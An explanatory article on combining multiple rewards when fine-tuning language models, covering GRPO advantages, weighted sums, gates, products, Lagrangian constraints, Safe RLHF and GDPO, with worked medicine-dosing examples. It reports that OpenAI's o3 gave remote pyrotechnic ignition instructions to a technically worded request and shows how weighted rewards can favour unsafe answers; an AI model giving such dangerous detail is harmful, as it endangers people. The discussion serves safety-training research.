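# Designing rewards for models that must serve several tasks, modalities and objectives at once

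## What changes when a model has more than one thing to be rewarded for?

A large language model first learns to predict the next words in a passage. It can then continue almost any document, but this training does little to favour a correct answer over a plausible wrong one, or a short answer over a rambling one. Developers therefore add further training in which the model writes responses, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Reward design is deciding how to produce that number. Developers train multimodal models, which handle images, video or sound as well as text, in the same way.

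A designer needs only one score when a response has to be good in one respect, but most uses require responses that are good in several. Suppose a parent photographs the dosing chart on a bottle of children's medicine and asks how much to give a child who weighs 20 kg. The chart lists 7.5 ml, with a limit of four doses in 24 hours. A good answer gives the right dose, is short enough to read at a bedside, and mentions the limit. Correctness, brevity and safety each need a score, and one of the scorers may be unable to process the photograph.

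### Training by reward

The model in training is called the policy, treated here as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In each round of training, several responses to a prompt, known as rollouts, are sampled from the policy, and a scorer assigns each one a reward. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with better-than-expected rewards more probable and the others less so. The next round samples from the adjusted policy. Training uses only the relative scores of the model's own rollouts, with no ideal answer to imitate, so a good answer that never appears among them cannot be rewarded.

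Without a brake, this process would push the policy as far as the scores allow. The usual brake is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment*, write the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given amount of drift from the reference model.

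Some recent recipes drop the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools, leaves it out to encourage exploration, and so does *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), where a rule-based check supplies the reward. This makes most sense when the scorer is a rule. A learned scorer often does badly on responses unlike those it was trained on, and the penalty helps keep the policy from drifting toward them. A rule that compares a final answer with the known one is less prone to this problem. But the penalty also preserves habits of the starting model that no reward measures, such as tone or caution, so dropping it is probably riskier for a general assistant than for a mathematics model.

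### Two sources of scores

One source is a reward model, a learned model that stands in for a human judge. To build one, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then fit a model whose scores predict those choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

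The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means minimising $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ over the recorded comparisons, where $r_w$ is the score of the preferred response and $r_l$ is the score of the other.

If two answers to the dosing question score 2 and 1, the formula predicts that 73% of choices will go to the first. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A reward model's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 2 does not by itself mean that an answer is good. This causes no trouble while one reward model does all the scoring, but it matters once its scores have to be compared or combined with scores from another source.

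*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models with a small added layer that outputs a number from those that write out a judgement in words. The preferences used to train them can come from AI systems as well as people. In one early case, developers trained a reward model on helpfulness labels from humans and harmlessness labels from a language model. The survey's introductory example is a chatbot that should be honest, harmless and helpful. The reward model ranks two replies on all three qualities and picks the less harmful one. This single preference already involves a trade-off between qualities, and the resulting score does not separately record how much each quality counted.

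The other source is a verifier, a rule or program that checks a response against a known answer, a test or a constraint. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the simplest form, in which the reward is 1 if the response matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For the dosing question, a verifier could extract the number of millilitres and compare it with 7.5. A word counter that checks a length limit is also a verifier. Verifiers take little compute and are consistent, but they need something definite to check, and no short program can decide whether a safety warning is adequate. They also accept right answers that the model reached by bad reasoning, a weakness that Zhong and colleagues note for any scheme that judges only the outcome.

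### From one score to an update

How much a model can learn from a reward of 1 depends on how its other attempts at the same question scored. A success adds little information if nearly every attempt succeeds, but a lot if most fail. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than some baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network called a critic to estimate the baseline, and the critic is typically about as large as the policy.

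Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) needs no critic. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it to train a mathematics model, DeepSeekMath, and later used it for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe its adoption since then as widespread and prove that it is asymptotically equivalent to an idealised algorithm with access to a function that gives the quality of the current policy at every step.

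GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the advantage of rollout $i$ as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. Suppose the policy produces four answers to the parent's question:

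- A: "7.5 ml."
- B: "7.5 ml, and no more than four doses in 24 hours."
- C: "5 ml, and no more than four doses in 24 hours." (The model has read the wrong row of the chart.)
- D: 150 words with the right dose, the limit, the spacing between doses and advice on when to ring a doctor.

A verifier that checks only the dose gives answers A to D rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A, B and D each get an advantage of +0.58 and C gets −1.73. Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation, which changes the advantages to +0.5 and −1.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, group size and the diversity of rewards among the things that affect how informative the estimate is. If all four answers had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing about correctness from the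 prompt.

The advantages then enter the training objective. For each rollout, GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of the rollout under the updated policy divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clipping limits how much a single batch of rollouts can change the policy. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, once answer B has become 1.2 times as likely as it was, making it likelier still adds nothing to this part of the objective. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response shares the same advantage, so the phrase about the daily limit in answer C takes the same push downwards as the wrong dose.

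Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of making rare successes stand out far more. If one of 16 rollouts is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87, whereas if eight are correct, each gets 1.00. Without the division, the figures would be 0.94 and 0.50. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the model gets right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. Some researchers have proposed removing the division for that reason, but the textbook notes that hard questions with a few correct answers would then count for less, even though the model may have the most to learn from them.

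### Objectives, tasks and modalities

People speak of "multiple rewards" in at least three situations, and the difficulties are not the same.

In the first case, several objectives, or qualities the response should have, apply to one response. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) proposes training multimodal models with a rule-based reward for verifiable correctness, a learned reward for subjective quality and a set of behavioural rewards that includes a length penalty. The paper reports that the combination outperforms any one of these approaches alone. The four answers about the medicine can illustrate such a set of scores. Suppose a word counter gives a reward of 1 to answers under 40 words, and a text-only reward model scores safety. Each cell below gives an invented reward, followed by the advantage GRPO would compute from that column alone.

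| Answer | Correct | Brief | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dose only | 1 → +0.58 | 1 → +0.58 | −1 → −1.61 |
| B: dose and limit | 1 → +0.58 | 1 → +0.58 | 1 → +0.23 |
| C: wrong dose, with limit | 0 → −1.73 | 1 → +0.58 | 1 → +0.23 |
| D: 150 words | 1 → +0.58 | 0 → −1.73 | 2 → +1.15 |

Only B is above average in every column. The brevity score raises A and the safety score lowers it, while the reverse is true for D. Somebody has to decide what A and D are worth overall, however accurate the individual scorers are.

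A task is a kind of prompt with its own way of being scored. The same model might train on chart questions and competition mathematics, which verifiers can score, and on image captions and open conversation, which need a reward model. GRPO compares rollouts only within a prompt, so it never compares a caption directly with a proof. But all the tasks share the same parameters, so an update that improves captions may make the model worse at mathematics. The number of prompts from each task affects which tasks improve at the expense of others.

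Standardising the rewards puts tasks on a common scale, but it does not account for each scorer's reliability. Suppose four captions are equally good, but a reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.50 because of noise. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the first and third captions advantages of +1.41 and −1.41. Both are larger in magnitude than the advantage a correct answer gets from a verifier when half the group is right. *OR Else* sets a minimum value for the divisor to avoid dividing by zero or nearly zero, but such a minimum helps here only if it is larger than the noise.

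A modality is a form of input or output, such as text, image, video or sound, and adding one changes the evidence a score is based on. The safety model in the table gave B and C the same score because it had only the text, and nothing in the text of C shows that 5 ml is the wrong dose. The dose verifier caught the error only because somebody had already read the chart and written down 7.5. But a policy that has seen many medicine leaflets in training might guess 7.5 ml from the child's weight without using the photograph, and the verifier would still give it full marks. A scorer generally needs access to the photograph to reward a policy for looking at it, and such scorers are harder to build. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* cites the expense of collecting good multimodal preference data and a shortage of effective open-source reward models for tasks that combine vision and language.

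Multiple tasks, modalities and objectives create separate problems, which are easy to confuse because a single training run can have all of them. Changing the weighting of brevity against safety will not help a scorer that cannot process the chart, and a better image judge does not affect whether mathematics prompts crowd out captioning.

In part of one sentence in their survey's conclusion, Ji and colleagues also name multimodal and multi-task settings as places where "static, scalar, and task-specific rewards often fall short". Their introduction adds that alignment becomes harder in these settings because human values there may be varied, changing or poorly specified. They support neither claim with an experiment or worked example, and move on to proposals such as rewards that adapt over time. The survey's citations also need checking, because its bibliography credits rule-based reward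 models to a "Doe et al." with no place of publication and gives several different papers the same preprint number. In a later revision of the abstract, Ji and colleagues describe a shift from single-task to "multi-objective and complex settings". In the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *A survey of progress in LLM alignment*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask how to specify rewards in scalar, token-level and multidimensional form.

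The phrase is a plausible diagnosis, and the dosing question illustrates each of its adjectives. A static reward applies the same balance of brevity and safety to a worried parent and to a pharmacist. A task-specific reward that checks millilitres can't score a caption. A scalar reward, meaning a single number, is the hardest of the three to avoid. A designer can keep the scores for correctness, brevity and safety separate at first, but each update moves one set of parameters in one direction, so the scores have to be combined either before or after the algorithm computes advantages.

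## How are several scores combined into one?

Any rule for turning several scores into one is called a scalarisation, and the most obvious is addition. For the four answers about the children's medicine, addition gives 3 points to the answer with the right dose and the daily limit, 3 to the 150-word answer, 2 to the answer with the wrong dose, and 1 to the bare correct dose. Parents would not rank the answers that way. Under GRPO, these totals give the bare correct dose an advantage of −1.51 and the wrong dose −0.30, so training would push the correct answer down five times as hard as the wrong one.

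### The Pareto front

Two outcomes can be compared without a rule for combining their scores if one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, so moving along it means giving up some of one objective to gain more of another. A scalarisation in effect chooses a point on the front.

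Take a new question with three possible answers, each scored from 0 to 1:

- A: accuracy 1, brevity 0. It is complete and far too long.
- B: accuracy 0.4, brevity 0.4.
- C: accuracy 0, brevity 1. It is one line long and wrong.

None of these dominates another, so all three are on the front. Which one wins depends on the rule.

### The main rules

**Weighted sum.** The designer gives each score $r_i$ a weight $w_i$ and adds:

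$$s=\sum_i w_i r_i$$

With weight $w$ on accuracy and $1-w$ on brevity, A scores $w$, C scores $1-w$ and B scores 0.4. At least one of $w$ and $1-w$ is 0.5 or more, so B never scores highest, whatever the weights.

**Product.** The combined score is $s=\prod_i r_i$. A and C each score 0 and B scores 0.16, so B wins. But the ranking depends on where each scale has its zero. If every $r_i$ goes up by 1, A and C each score 2 and B scores 1.96, so B loses. The same shift would not change the ranking under a weighted sum. Since the zero point of an ordinary reward model is arbitrary, multiplying raw scores makes little sense.

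**Minimum and Tchebycheff.** The minimum, $s=\min_i r_i$, counts only the worst score, and again picks B. Tchebycheff scalarisation is a more adjustable version that measures how far each score falls short of a target $z_i$ and counts the largest weighted shortfall:

$$s=-\max_i\, w_i\,(z_i-r_i)$$

With both targets at 1, B wins when the weight on accuracy is between 0.375 and 0.625, and A or C wins outside that range. Both rules need scores on comparable scales and ignore any improvement in a score that isn't currently the worst.

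**Gated reward.** One score counts only if another has reached a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_k=g\,r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the score behind the gate, and $g$ is 1 when the other score is at least $t$ and 0 when it is lower. The designer then adds the gated score to the rest. Gating is more a way to prioritize some scores than to balance them all. If brevity counts only when accuracy is at least 0.5, the answers' totals are 1, 0.4 and 0, so A wins.

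**Constraint.** The designer maximises one quantity and sets a limit on another. In the form that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives, $r$ is a reward, $c$ is a cost such as harmfulness, $d$ is the most cost allowed on average, and training works on

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r-\lambda\,(c-d)\big]$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight on the cost. The designer chooses a limit $d$ on the average cost, and the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ after each round of training. It raises $\lambda$ if the average cost is above $d$ and lowers it, though never below zero, if the average cost is below $d$.

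The table compares the rules that score each answer directly.

| Rule | A | B | C | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A or C |
| Product | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | B |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | B |
| Tchebycheff, equal weights, targets of 1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 | B |
| Brevity gated on accuracy of 0.5, then added | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | A |

### Balance on average and balance in each answer

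A policy can give different answers to the same prompt. One that gives A half the time and C half the time averages 0.5 on both objectives, which beats B on both. So B is on the front for single answers but not for policies. Yet every user of the mixed policy gets an answer that is either far too long or wrong. The two averages alone can't distinguish this policy from one whose every answer scores 0.5 on both objectives.

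The product and the minimum distinguish the mixed policy from B if the scorer applies them to each answer. The minimum is 0 for every answer from the mixed policy and 0.4 for B. Averaging each score across answers before taking the minimum would give the mixed policy 0.5 and bring the problem back.

Constraints have the same weakness when the limit applies to an average. Suppose the goal is to maximize brevity while keeping accuracy at 0.4 or higher. If every answer must meet the limit, C is excluded and B is the briefest answer left. If only the average must meet it, a policy can give A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time, for an average accuracy of 0.4 and an average brevity of 0.6. Using a Lagrange multiplier leads to this second solution. For any fixed $\lambda$, the training objective is brevity plus $\lambda$ times accuracy, minus a constant. This is a weighted sum, so B never scores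 highest.

Mixing also makes weighted sums more powerful than they appear to be in the three-answer example. If a policy follows one strategy with some probability and another strategy otherwise, its average scores lie on the straight line between the averages of those two strategies. The set of achievable averages is therefore convex (it has no dents), and for every point on its front there are weights that make that point a maximum, though other points may tie with it. In the example, the front is the line from A to C. With equal weights, all the points on that line tie, and any other weights pick one end. A KL penalty breaks the tie by keeping the policy near its reference model. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, then with equal weights the policy gives A and C 42% of the time each and B 16% of the time.

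A trained network has no such guarantee. The argument assumes that a developer can mix strategies freely on every prompt, but a network has one set of parameters for all prompts, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour. Training also moves in small steps and can stall before it reaches the best policy. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, note that classical guarantees usually rest on convexity or determinism, which do not fully apply to language models. They cite an analysis of when weighted sums can recover the full front, but it also needs strong assumptions.

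Rules that in theory favour balance have a similar problem. Lu and Jiang tried nine scalarisation methods, including a weighted sum, a Lagrangian and a smoothed Tchebycheff rule. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small open model, these three methods improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy.

### Changing the weights or adding a gate

A developer who cares more about accuracy than brevity would naturally give accuracy more weight. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 40,000 competition mathematics problems with two rewards: 1 for a correct final answer and 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They used ordinary GRPO and their variant, GDPO, which standardises each reward separately before adding them.

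Staying within the length limit was much easier than solving the mathematics problems. With equal weights, a smaller model in the same study reached a nearly full length score within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell at first. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The first two reductions had very little effect. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, they moved the share of responses over the limit by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points under GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

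Problems that the model can't solve are probably part of the explanation. If all 16 rollouts are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the weight, so a length reward with a weight of 0.25 has the same effect as one with a weight of 1. GDPO keeps the weight but still trains the model towards shorter wrong answers.

A gate removes that push by giving the length reward only to correct responses. Liu and colleagues added one next, so a group of 16 wrong answers earned no reward. The table gives the results without and with the gate, using equal weights in both cases.

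| Test set | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.2% → 53.3% | 2.1% → 29.2% | 53.1% → 57.7% | 0.2% → 12.3% |
| AMC | 83.8% → 82.9% | 0.6% → 8.6% | 84.0% → 85.9% | 0.3% → 3.8% |
| MATH | 94.1% → 93.2% | 0.5% → 2.7% | 93.9% → 93.9% | 0.1% → 1.4% |
| Minerva | 53.2% → 53.2% | 0.2% → 2.5% | 53.8% → 53.4% | 0.1% → 1.0% |
| Olympiad | 60.2% → 59.1% | 1.1% → 10.3% | 59.7% → 60.8% | 0.4% → 6.2% |

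The gate relaxed the length limit in every case, but it did not always improve accuracy. Accuracy rose on three of the five sets under GDPO, while under GRPO it rose only on AIME and fell on three others. The 4.6-point gain on AIME amounts to between one and two problems, because the 2024 AIME has only 30. Before this training, the model scored 55.4% on AIME and went over the limit 85.6% of the time. Compared with that starting point, the gated GDPO model was more accurate and its responses were far shorter, whereas the ungated models lost accuracy as their responses got shorter.

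Liu and colleagues have good evidence that the weight on length works as a designer would expect once the gate is in place. Lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses on both MATH and AIME. Their claim that gating "completely" solves the problem of the easy reward taking over is stronger than their results support.

### When safety is one term among several

Weights are a particular concern when one of the scores measures safety. Suppose the reward is the plain average of correctness, completeness, clarity and safety. A fully detailed answer to a dangerous request scores 1, 1, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.75. An answer that explains the general principle but withholds the dangerous detail scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, for an average of 0.70. The unsafe answer gets the higher reward because its advantage on the other three scores outweighs its lower safety score.

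Doubling the weight on safety reverses the result. But the three other scores together favoured the unsafe answer by 1.2 points, and adding three more quality scores with similar gaps would raise that to 2.4. The doubled weight would then be too small, even though the safety scorer has not changed. If some scores come from reward models with no upper limit, no fixed weight is large enough for every case.

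A gate or veto avoids this because high scores elsewhere can't make up for failing it. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) use one in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* to train a model to talk with dementia patients. They give any dialogue that a safety judge flags a fixed negative advantage, however well it did otherwise.

Making the whole reward depend on a threshold discards information. Suppose the reward is zero unless safety reaches 0.5, and four rollouts have safety scores of 0.05, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.48. All four get zero, so the model gets no signal that the last is nearly acceptable. A policy that starts far below the threshold may never reach it. Above the threshold, further improvements in safety earn no extra reward.

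A gate's sharp cutoff also magnifies the scorer's mistakes. A response with a true safety score of 0.55 passes if the scorer is perfect. If the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the response fails about 31% of the time and loses its entire reward. Gates therefore work better for scores that a verifier can check, such as whether an answer is correct, than for learned judgements of safety near the borderline.

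### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually specific account of how OpenAI combined two scores in a method used for GPT-5. OpenAI had previously trained models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. This works badly for dual-use requests, which may be innocent or malicious. OpenAI's o3 model gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

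The newer method scores the response rather than the request. For each safety-related prompt,

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h$, also from 0 to 1, is helpfulness. Helpfulness can be direct, meaning that the response does what the user asked, or indirect, meaning that it explains a refusal well and offers safe alternatives.

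To use invented numbers, a complete answer to a dangerous request has $h=1$ and $s=0$ and earns 0, while a bare refusal with $h=0.1$ and $s=1$ earns 0.1. A refusal that offers useful alternatives might have $h=0.6$ and $s=1$ and earn 0.6, so the reward favors it over a bare refusal. Because $s$ varies smoothly, a slightly less harmful response also earns slightly more, whereas a gate gives the same reward to every response below its threshold.

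Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly keeping to the safety policy, but because the product varies smoothly, it enforces the policy strictly only where $s$ is 0. A fully helpful response with a mild violation ($h=1$, $s=0.7$) earns 0.7, more than the safe alternative's 0.6. Whether this matters depends on how low the safety model scores borderline responses.

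To test the method, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. An automated grader rated the version trained with the method safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe elsewhere. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, that version scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. A plain refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and suitable alternatives 3, so some of the increase comes from training that rewarded what the scale measures.

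The human evaluation is more persuasive because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts and judged 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 showed larger gains over o3. It was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability.

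None of these experiments isolates the effect of multiplying the scores. The new version also learned from different example responses before reinforcement learning began, and Yuan and colleagues did not compare the product with a weighted sum or a gate. They have good evidence that the full method works better than training for refusals, but much less evidence about how much of the improvement is due to the formula.

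### Constraints in practice

The standard example of constrained training is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), in which a group at Peking University applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also labeled each response safe or unsafe. Separating the questions raised agreement between annotators from 61.65% for a single overall preference to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.

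Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the remaining data, which included labels marking responses as safe or unsafe. The labels matter because a limit on cost needs a fixed zero, which rankings alone do not provide. They added a term to the cost model's training that favours positive scores for unsafe responses and negative scores for safe ones, which puts zero at the boundary between the two.

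Their stated goal was for every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They observed that reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin. Limiting the average lets a mixture of A and C beat B. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1. Without a margin, the policy meets the limit even though one response in ten is badly harmful.

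The results were nevertheless good for their time. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the group's own test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels. Each later round also added new adversarial prompts and annotations, so the fall reflects the whole process, not just the multiplier. A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, very high and very low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the middle weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the moving multiplier. However, the test covered only seven values, and a fixed weight between 2 and 5 might have done better.

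Meta's version, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization, applies many constraints at once. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The Perfect Blend* for models that must handle several kinds of task. *The Perfect Blend* objects that developers choose reward weights by intuition and that the results do not generalise. The method replaces a single cost model with a "mixture of judges", some of them rules and others language models, each of which checks whether a response satisfies a particular constraint. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) restates the method formally. A response is acceptable only if it satisfies every constraint, and drift from the reference model is subject to a hard limit, whereas most methods penalise it. A survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), gives the reported gains over standard methods as 7.4% on AlpacaEval-2, a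 test of general chat, and 12.5% on Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts. It also notes that using several judges and reward models requires extra computation. As with safe-completions, the figures are for a complete recipe, which includes a preliminary stage of preference training as well as the constraints.

Constrained training is also harder to run than a weighted sum, because the multiplier changes while the policy does. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which proposes an alternative, calls Safe RLHF more complex and unstable than standard training from human feedback. Researchers who favour the method ran into the same difficulty when they extended it to images. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, found that simple updates to the multiplier could make a multimodal model collapse, and so they put a ceiling on it:

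$$\lambda\leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_{[0,\,\nu_{\max}]}\big[\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C-b)\big]$$

Here $J_C$ is the average cost, $b$ the limit, $\alpha$ the step size and $\nu_{\max}$ the ceiling. The projection moves any value outside the range to the nearest end of the range. In the main run, the starting model exceeded the cost limit, and the multiplier quickly rose to the ceiling. It stayed there for a time, then oscillated as the cost approached the limit, and finally fell to zero.

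When the multiplier was fixed, the outcome depended heavily on its value, and extreme settings produced gibberish. Letting it change during training produced a model that beat the original about 70% of the time on both helpfulness and safety, almost regardless of the starting value. Balancing the two objectives still meant a smaller gain in safety than training for safety alone. On the paper's own test set, a LLaVA-1.5 model trained only for safety beat the original on safety 95.7% of the time, whereas the constrained version did so 57.9% of the time and won on helpfulness 77.0% of the time. GPT-4o judged all of these comparisons.

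The cost model may be the weaker part of such a system. With 5,000 training comparisons, Ji, Chen and colleagues got 82.2% accuracy from their reward model but only 54.5% from their cost model, barely better than guessing. The cost model needed 15,000 comparisons to reach 79.3%. A multiplier can't correct for this, because it depends on the cost model's output. If the cost model misses a kind of harm, the multiplier falls even though the harm continues.

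*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF that address the weakness of limiting only the average cost. HC-RLHF requires a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD limits the whole distribution of costs. Unlike a limit on the average, a limit on the distribution can rule out a policy whose nine mild responses offset one dangerous one.

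## What is lost when rewards are added before they are normalised?

GRPO standardises rewards within the group before the model learns from them, whatever weights the designer chooses. Developers who use several rewards usually add them first and standardise the total. In *GDPO* (ICML 2026), Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that this order discards information, so their variant standardises each reward before adding them.

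### Advantage collapse

Suppose a group contains two answers, each of which can earn 1 for being correct and 1 for being brief. If their totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. (This calculation and those below divide by $G-1$ in the standard deviation, as Liu and colleagues do.) Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, because the gap between the totals and their standard deviation both double. Totals of 1 and 2 also give the same advantages.

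Ignoring order, the six possible pairs of totals normalise to only two results: ±0.71 if the totals differ and zero if they match. Liu and colleagues call this a collapse of the reward signal. They argue that totals of 0 and 2 should produce a stronger update than 0 and 1, because the better answer has met both objectives.

A group of two is the extreme case, since any two different totals standardise to the same pair of advantages. Larger groups keep the relative gaps between totals, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall size of those gaps, so totals of 0, 0, 1 and 1 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding the rewards also loses the information about which rewards made up each total. An accurate but long answer and a wrong but brief one each total 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage however large the group is.

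The second loss also occurs with continuous scores. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that under GRPO, a rollout's rewards affect its advantage only through their total. Exact ties are rare with continuous scores, but two very different captions with nearly equal totals still get nearly equal advantages.

### How GDPO works

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, has three steps. First, it standardises each reward $k$ separately within the group:

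$$A_{k,i}=\frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

Then it adds the results for each rollout, applying the designer's weights at this point:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k A_{k,i}$$

Finally, it standardises these sums over the whole batch of prompts:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon}$$

When the totals are 0 and 2, the two answers get −0.71 and +0.71 for correctness and the same for brevity, so their sums are −1.41 and +1.41. When the totals are 0 and 1, the answers differ on only one reward, so the other contributes nothing and the sums are −0.71 and +0.71.

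The last step preserves this two-to-one ratio because it divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. It also subtracts the batch mean, but that is already zero because each group's advantages average zero. The division stops the advantages from growing as a designer adds rewards. Liu and colleagues found that some training runs failed to converge without this step.

An earlier method, MO-GRPO (Ichihara and colleagues, 2025), had a similar aim. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes it as designed to reweight rewards according to their variances, so that each has a comparable influence. One way to do this is to divide each reward by its standard deviation within the group, which is also GDPO's first step.

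### Which distinctions GDPO recovers

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can provide a signal when all the totals are equal. In their example, three rollouts receive rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one objective and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each rollout an advantage of zero, while they state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages.

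With equal weights, standardising each reward before adding them gives all three responses a total of zero. The first reward standardises to (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and the second to (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), so the two cancel. The same happens in any group where two rewards always add up to the same total, because one falls by exactly as much as the other rises. Unequal weights would prevent the cancellation, but they would also make the totals differ under GRPO.

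GDPO can give different advantages to rollouts with the same total reward if the totals vary elsewhere in the group. Suppose one of four answers is correct but long, two are wrong but brief, and the last is wrong and long. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO gives the first three answers an advantage of +0.50 each. GDPO gives the correct answer +0.63 and the brief wrong ones +0.37. The correct answer scores higher because only one rollout was correct, whereas two were brief. If two had been correct but long and one wrong but brief, the brief answer would have scored higher.

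With three or more rewards, GDPO can also produce a signal when every rollout has the same total. For example, three rewards might score four rollouts as (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each rollout's total is 1, but GDPO gives the first two +0.13 and the others −0.13, again only because the first two rollouts' successes were rarer.

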